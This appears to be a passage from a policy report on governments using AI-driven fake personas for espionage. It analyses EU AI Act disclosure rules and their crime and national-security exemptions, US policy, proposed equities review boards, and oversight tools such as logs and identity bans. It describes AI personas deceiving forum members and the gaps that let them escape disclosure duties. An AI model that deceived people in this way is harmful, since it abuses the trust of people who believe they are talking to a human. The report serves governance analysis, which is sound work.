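A persona that nobody discovers makes nobody suspicious, but the more personas an agency runs, the more likely it is that at least one will be exposed. If, for illustration, each had a 1% chance of exposure in a year, an agency running ten would have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one exposure, and an agency running a thousand would be nearly certain of it. Personas built on the same software would not fail independently, so exposures might be rarer but would reveal many personas at once. Either way, an official who approves one persona at a time will underestimate the risk to everyone else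 who does the kind of work the persona claims to do.

### Was there a norm to erode?

The standard reply is that states have always spied, know that others spy on them, and mostly tolerate it beyond expelling a few diplomats. On this view, using a false name on a forum is no worse than using one at an embassy party, so there was never a rule for AI personas to break.

The reply is largely right about fake accounts in general. The American military was using them by 2010 and GCHQ by 2011, and German services later had hundreds. The eleven norms for state conduct in cyberspace that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2015 do not mention fake accounts. Platforms made the rules against them, and no government ever committed to following those rules when spying abroad.

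A norm against fake accounts could exist even though all states run them. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state which breaks a rule and pleads an exception confirms the rule. Exposed governments do tend to deny their fake accounts or call them mistakes. But in spying, denial is weak evidence of a norm, because a service that saw nothing wrong with an operation would still deny it to keep it secret. It would be stronger evidence if a government admitted the operation and apologised for the method, or if victims complained that it broke a rule and not only that it harmed them.

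By those tests, there is some evidence of narrower norms about whom a service may deceive and whom it may pretend to be. In 2011 CENTCOM felt it had to promise that its persona software would not be used to address Americans. The deans objected to using vaccinators as cover, not to the hunt for bin Laden, and the White House answered them in writing. The journalist statute and the CIA's policy against using clergy and Peace Corps volunteers are similar. All of them accept spying but put certain identities off limits.

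AI personas put these norms at risk. To use a real reporter or vaccinator, an agency had to recruit one, and somebody might refuse or report the approach, but it can have software claim to be either without recruiting anyone. An agency could create a hundred fake nurses without breaking any existing promise. Some reformers therefore want a list of identities that no state persona may adopt.

The last objection is that restraint may go unnoticed. If an agency quietly decides not to create fake nurse personas, outsiders cannot tell, and its rivals have no reason to follow. The CIA's order had this problem for nine months, until the White House announced it. Outsiders still cannot check whether an agency keeps a public promise, but critics can cite the promise when something leaks. It is more important for such an announcement to persuade patients and sources than rival services.

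The clearest proof that a norm exists would be a government giving up a useful cover because of a stated rule. The vaccination pledge comes close, but by August 2013 the Taliban had already told parents that vaccinators were spies, so the cover may no longer have been very useful to the CIA.

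## Proposed reviews and the exemptions in disclosure law

A rule that every AI must identify itself to the people it talks to would, taken literally, make AI personas illegal. The European Union has had such a rule since August 2026, but it exempts nearly everyone who would run a persona for a state. The United States has no such general rule. Scholars there have instead proposed a board that would decide case by case when the government may use fabricated people and recordings.

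### The European duty to disclose

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, requires developers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. Breaking the rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

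Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, an AI agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. It must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks, and it will probably have to repeat the notice in conversations where people may form an attachment. Tomas, the invented engineer in the drone-building forum, would therefore have to introduce himself as a program working for American special forces.

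The disclosure duty covers only AI that interacts with people directly. The European Commission excludes text that a human correspondent has properly reviewed and sent, though the possibility of human review is not enough. The operator who tried to recruit sources in Syria seems to have worked roughly this way, with Claude drafting and translating. Two personas could therefore send a target identical messages, but the duty would apply only to the one without an officer reviewing and sending them.

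A separate rule for pictures applies to the people who use an AI system, not only to its maker. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must label it. The European Commission counts realistic pictures of invented people as deepfakes if those people could plausibly exist, so a face like Katie Jones's would need a label. Makers must also put a machine-readable mark in the pictures, sound, video and text that their systems generate. The labelling rule for text applies only to text published to inform the public, so it does not cover private messages.

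Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes an amending law that took effect a few days earlier and gave makers of older generative systems until 2 December to add the marks. That deadline has passed, so the whole article now applies. The Act's heavier duties for high-risk systems, including some that police use, will not apply until December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

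### The exemption for investigating crime

The duty to disclose does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, if there are appropriate safeguards for other people's rights. Similar exemptions apply to the duties to label deepfakes and to add machine-readable marks. The European Commission lists an "AI-undercover agent" among its examples of exempt systems, so European officials foresaw something like Overwatch.

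The authorising law must clearly specify the purposes and circumstances of the permitted use, but it need not mention particular AI systems. The European Commission thinks it is enough if such use is generally envisaged as part of the activity the law authorises. It is debatable whether older statutes on undercover policing meet this test. Germany's code of criminal procedure, for example, defines undercover investigators as police officers, so a defence lawyer could argue that it does not cover software.

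Whether the exemption applies depends on the purpose of each deployment. Overwatch's Jason, the invented 14-year-old who attracts men looking for children, would easily qualify in a country whose law authorises such decoys. Heidi, the divorced activist, would not qualify if police used her to follow lawful protests. They might say they were preventing crime, a purpose vague enough to cover a lot of surveillance, but they would still need a law authorising it.

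The exemption removes only the duty to disclose, so an exempt persona can still be unlawful. National rules on evidence still apply, and a defendant may learn in court that he was talking to an AI. The Act also bans some uses of AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the bans include deceptive techniques that distort someone's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, and the exploitation of a person's age, disability or economic situation. The Commission's summary lists no police exception to either ban. A police persona that kept persuading an indebted man until he agreed to commit a crime might break both, though no court seems to have considered the question.

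### Military and national security uses

*Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from all of these rules. The exemption applies no matter who operates the system, so it also covers a contractor working for an intelligence service. It extends to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU for those purposes, and the text does not specify whose national security it means. An American or Chinese intelligence service that used an AI persona to question people in Paris could apparently rely on it.

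The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The European Commission explains that a company selling one product to both police and intelligence services has to comply with the Act, although an intelligence service may then use the product without being bound by it. If an intelligence service lends its persona software to the police for an ordinary fraud case, the Act applies to that use.

National security and policing are hard to separate in practice. EU judges have defined national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise the state or society, such as terrorism, so a persona watching a violent extremist group could serve both purposes. According to a 2024 article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, this difficulty is one possible limit on the exclusion, and a future ruling could narrow the exclusion to fit the EU court's earlier case law.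 For now, a European intelligence service's personas are subject to national law, such as the German rulings on undercover officers.

Other disclosure laws have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI calls on its members to ensure that people are notified when they are dealing with an AI, but does not require them to apply the convention to national security. California's 2018 bot law does not cover a persona that only collects information, because it forbids bots to hide what they are only when the aim is to sell something or influence a vote.

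### The American memorandum of 2024

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, the month The Intercept published JSOC's request. An accompanying framework listed prohibited uses of AI in national security systems and "high-impact" uses that needed extra safeguards.

The prohibition most relevant to personas was on profiling, targeting or tracking people solely because they exercise rights such as free speech. It would have stopped an intelligence agency from targeting a student group with a persona only because of the students' opinions, but not if the agency had any other reason.

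High-impact uses included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and relying on AI alone to produce finished intelligence analysis. Neither list mentioned fake identities or software that poses as a human. The framework also had a general test for AI whose output was a principal basis for actions that put privacy, human rights or international norms at significant risk. An agency that decided its persona met this test would have had to assess the risks, test the system, keep a human overseeing it and enter it in an annual inventory. But the agency itself decided whether the persona met the test, and its chief AI officer could waive the safeguards.

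On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had called for the memorandum. Three days later he ordered a review of what agencies had done under it. It is unclear how much of the 2024 framework they still follow. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, the demand that Anthropic refused. None of these changes seems to deal with personas. That leaves the older law on covert action, which does not cover collection, and the rules in Executive Order 12333 on joining American groups.

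### The deepfakes equities process

Daniel Byman, the Georgetown scholar who told The Intercept that JSOC's request might look hypocritical, had begun working on a remedy before the request became public. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) argued that democratic governments should be wary of deepfakes but would almost certainly consider using them. As evidence, they cited the CIA's vaccination ruse, in which the United States risked public health to pursue one valuable target. They suggested an international code of conduct and a US "Deepfakes Equities Process", in which an equity is an agency's stake in a decision.

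The model for the proposed review is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the US government uses when an agency discovers a software flaw unknown to the maker. The agency may want to keep the flaw secret and use it for hacking, while other agencies that run the software may want it fixed. *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the steps with an FBI employee who finds a flaw in Microsoft Word. The FBI reports it to a secretariat, typically run by the NSA, which tells its contacts at the ten participating agencies within one business day. Any of them can claim an interest in using the flaw. If the agencies disagree and cannot reach a consensus, a majority vote decides. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.

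An agency planning to use a deepfake would first submit its plan to a similar board. Byman and colleagues wanted the Justice Department on the board to check the law, the Treasury to consider financial markets, and the Commerce Department to anticipate the anger of social media companies whose users the government had fooled. They also suggested including pollsters with security clearances. Deepfakes differ from flaws, they note, because governments make them rather than discover them, and because almost anybody can retaliate with one.

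Byman (2024) developed the idea further in *Government Use Of Deepfakes*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies report written with the law lecturer Daniel Linna and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian. The report proposes a commission chaired by a senior member of the National Security Council staff, with one member each from the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the State Department, the Treasury and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. A member of civil society with a security clearance might also join to represent the public. The commission would start from a presumption against deepfakes, and the president would have to approve any use it recommended. Later the government might approve whole categories in advance, and in a war the president could delegate the decision to the secretary of defense.

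The commission would ask seven questions:

- Will the deepfake work, and could the government achieve the same thing without deception?
- How many people will see it, and who are they?
- Could it harm innocent civilians?
- Is it legal under international law?
- Whom does it target or portray, and how prominent are they?
- What is it for?
- Could someone trace it back to the government?

Byman and his co-authors presented five invented scenarios to six people with experience of security or technology, including retired generals and a former head of a US intelligence agency. The group largely accepted deepfakes as a response to an immediate threat, as retaliation for another government's deepfakes, or as a way to teach people about the technology. They all rejected a government deceiving its own population. They disagreed about who should decide. One retired American general wanted a presidential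 finding for any deepfake of a national leader, while a former White House lawyer thought the CIA could decide alone if it already had a finding for the operation.

Four of the five scenarios involve changing what people believe or do. In the fifth, a drug company sets a trap by leaving false designs for hackers to steal. None is about collecting intelligence.

### JSOC's request before the board

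If the commission had existed in October 2024, it probably would not have seen JSOC's request. Agencies would go to the commission with plans to use a deepfake, and JSOC was only telling companies what it hoped they would develop. The process for software flaws starts earlier, when an agency acquires the flaw. A commission that started equally early would review persona software before JSOC bought it, when it could still ask for things JSOC had left out, such as a log.

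Suppose instead that JSOC already had its five invented people and wanted to use them in forums where an armed group finds recruits. JSOC would immediately struggle to answer the question about alternatives, because an officer can read a public forum without showing a face. If it answered that the selfie videos were for passing identity checks, the Treasury's member might point out that banks rely on the same kind of check.

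JSOC would do better on audience size, since a few forum members would see the videos, not a whole country. It would also do well on international law, because Byman and his co-authors report that scholars generally do not regard online espionage as violating another state's sovereignty. The Justice Department member would want to know whether any of the forums was American, because the rules on undisclosed participation would then apply.

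The question about the target does not fit personas well, because it was written mostly with fake videos of presidents and generals in mind, and JSOC's faces do not portray real people. The people who need protection are the forum members who believe the personas are real. The question about harm is a better place to consider them, especially anyone the armed group might punish for talking.

JSOC's purpose would be the weakest part of its case. Routine collection is neither retaliation nor education, and it responds to an immediate threat only if the armed group is about to attack someone. On tracing, *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, 2024) argues that the public usually finds out about a deepfake eventually, because journalists check, detection improves and agencies leak out of pride. The paper is about influence operations, where a fake has to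 circulate. A persona with ten contacts might go undetected for longer, but if one of the five were caught, investigators could look for the others through the software they share.

The commission would probably have approved a few personas for use against the named group for a limited time, and refused a general licence to use them in forums. That decision would have been better than any the law required.

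The process would work less well for a persona that uses a language model. Six officials can review every sentence of a fake video before its release, but they cannot review a persona's conversations in advance. They could approve only its instructions, without knowing whether the model would follow them. Presidential approval would also become impractical with thousands of personas, so the government would soon approve categories in advance, and each new persona would go unexamined.

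JSOC could fairly object that an officer who types under a false name does not need the president's signature, so a persona with a generated face should not need it either. Congress decided in 1991 that collection does not require a presidential finding. A sensible compromise would keep the commission for software that conducts conversations itself or runs more personas than JSOC's officers could, since Congress did not have those cases in mind.

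Such a commission would also be weaker than it appears. The software process is government policy that outsiders know mainly from one document published in 2017, and the NSA, which runs its secretariat, is also one of the agencies that wants to keep flaws secret. A civil society member with a clearance could object in meetings but not in public. Byman and colleagues still make a good case for including one. They imagine a health specialist warning that a leaked deepfake could make people distrust official advice on vaccines, a risk that military planners would not think of. Such a specialist might have stopped the CIA's vaccination drive.

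### Outlawing counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed much stricter rules in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (The Atlantic, May 2023), which compared AI that passes for human with forged money. Forgery is a serious crime mainly because enough of it would destroy confidence in all money, and Dennett thought that fake people threaten the trust on which democracy depends in the same way. He called for severe penalties for making them or passing them on, and for technical marks like the patterns that stop photocopiers from copying banknotes. He counted governments among the powerful bodies that might use fake people to control everyone else's attention.

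The Pakistani vaccination figures support his comparison, since one fake vaccination drive made parents distrust real vaccinators. The law on forgery also offers a precedent for restraining states. A 1929 convention obliges its members to punish forging foreign currency as severely as forging their own. Governments have forged enemy money anyway, as Germany did with British banknotes in the Second World War, but a government caught doing so cannot claim that this is normal.

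A complete ban would also forbid the persona that approaches the arms broker. Dennett's defenders could answer that the government could still send an undercover officer, and that a ban would mainly restore the old limit on how many people an intelligence service could approach. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a government rarely prosecutes its own intelligence service for doing what the government asked.

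Newer proposals mostly concern influence operations. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues suggested a UN-backed observatory to gather evidence on coordinated AI accounts. The observatory could expose a state's propaganda network, but it would find little evidence of a persona that mostly listens.

### Five tools compared

The cases in this report suggest five tools for controlling state personas, some of which already exist for related purposes. Britain and Germany require outside approval for some undercover contact, and AI companies can refuse to supply a model.

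A government could also put certain identities off limits, as the CIA did with vaccination workers. The law of war has a narrower rule, which forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy through perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to trust in a legal protection and then betraying that trust. Byman and his co-authors give the example of an email that invites enemy fighters to meet a Red Cross representative and leads them into an ambush. An invented Red Cross nurse who only asked questions would probably not break this rule, so a peacetime list would have to ban posing as nurses, aid workers, reporters, clergy and crisis line volunteers for any purpose.

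Delayed public counts would work like the yearly totals of source authorisations that Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes. Such counts can reveal little. The first public figure from the American process for software flaws was that the government disclosed 39 flaws to companies in fiscal year 2023, without saying how many it kept secret.

| Tool | What it would have caught | Main weakness |
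|---|---|---|
| Outside approval before use | US officers joining closed groups under masked engagement; a persona like Heidi aimed at lawful protesters | Reviewers know only what the application tells them, and cannot read thousands of them |
| Identities put off limits | The false vaccination drive; the FBI agent who posed as a reporter | Does nothing for people deceived by an ordinary invented engineer |
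| Logs and audit | Poor supervision of contractors in the campaign against China's vaccine | Useless unless someone independent reads them |
| Delayed public counts | The growth of the US military's fake accounts; Overwatch's lack of known arrests | Reveals scale but not targets, and only afterwards |
| Supplier refusal | Some of the Syrian operator's requests to Claude | An agency can run an open-weight model itself |

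Several of these tools depend on a log of every conversation. A judge who renews an approval needs to read the earlier conversations, and an agency cannot count its personas honestly without a record of them. But the log also contains information about everyone who talked to a persona, including hobbyists and lonely people of no intelligence interest. The agency would need to keep the log long enough for an inspector to check it, then delete the parts about people it had no reason to deceive.
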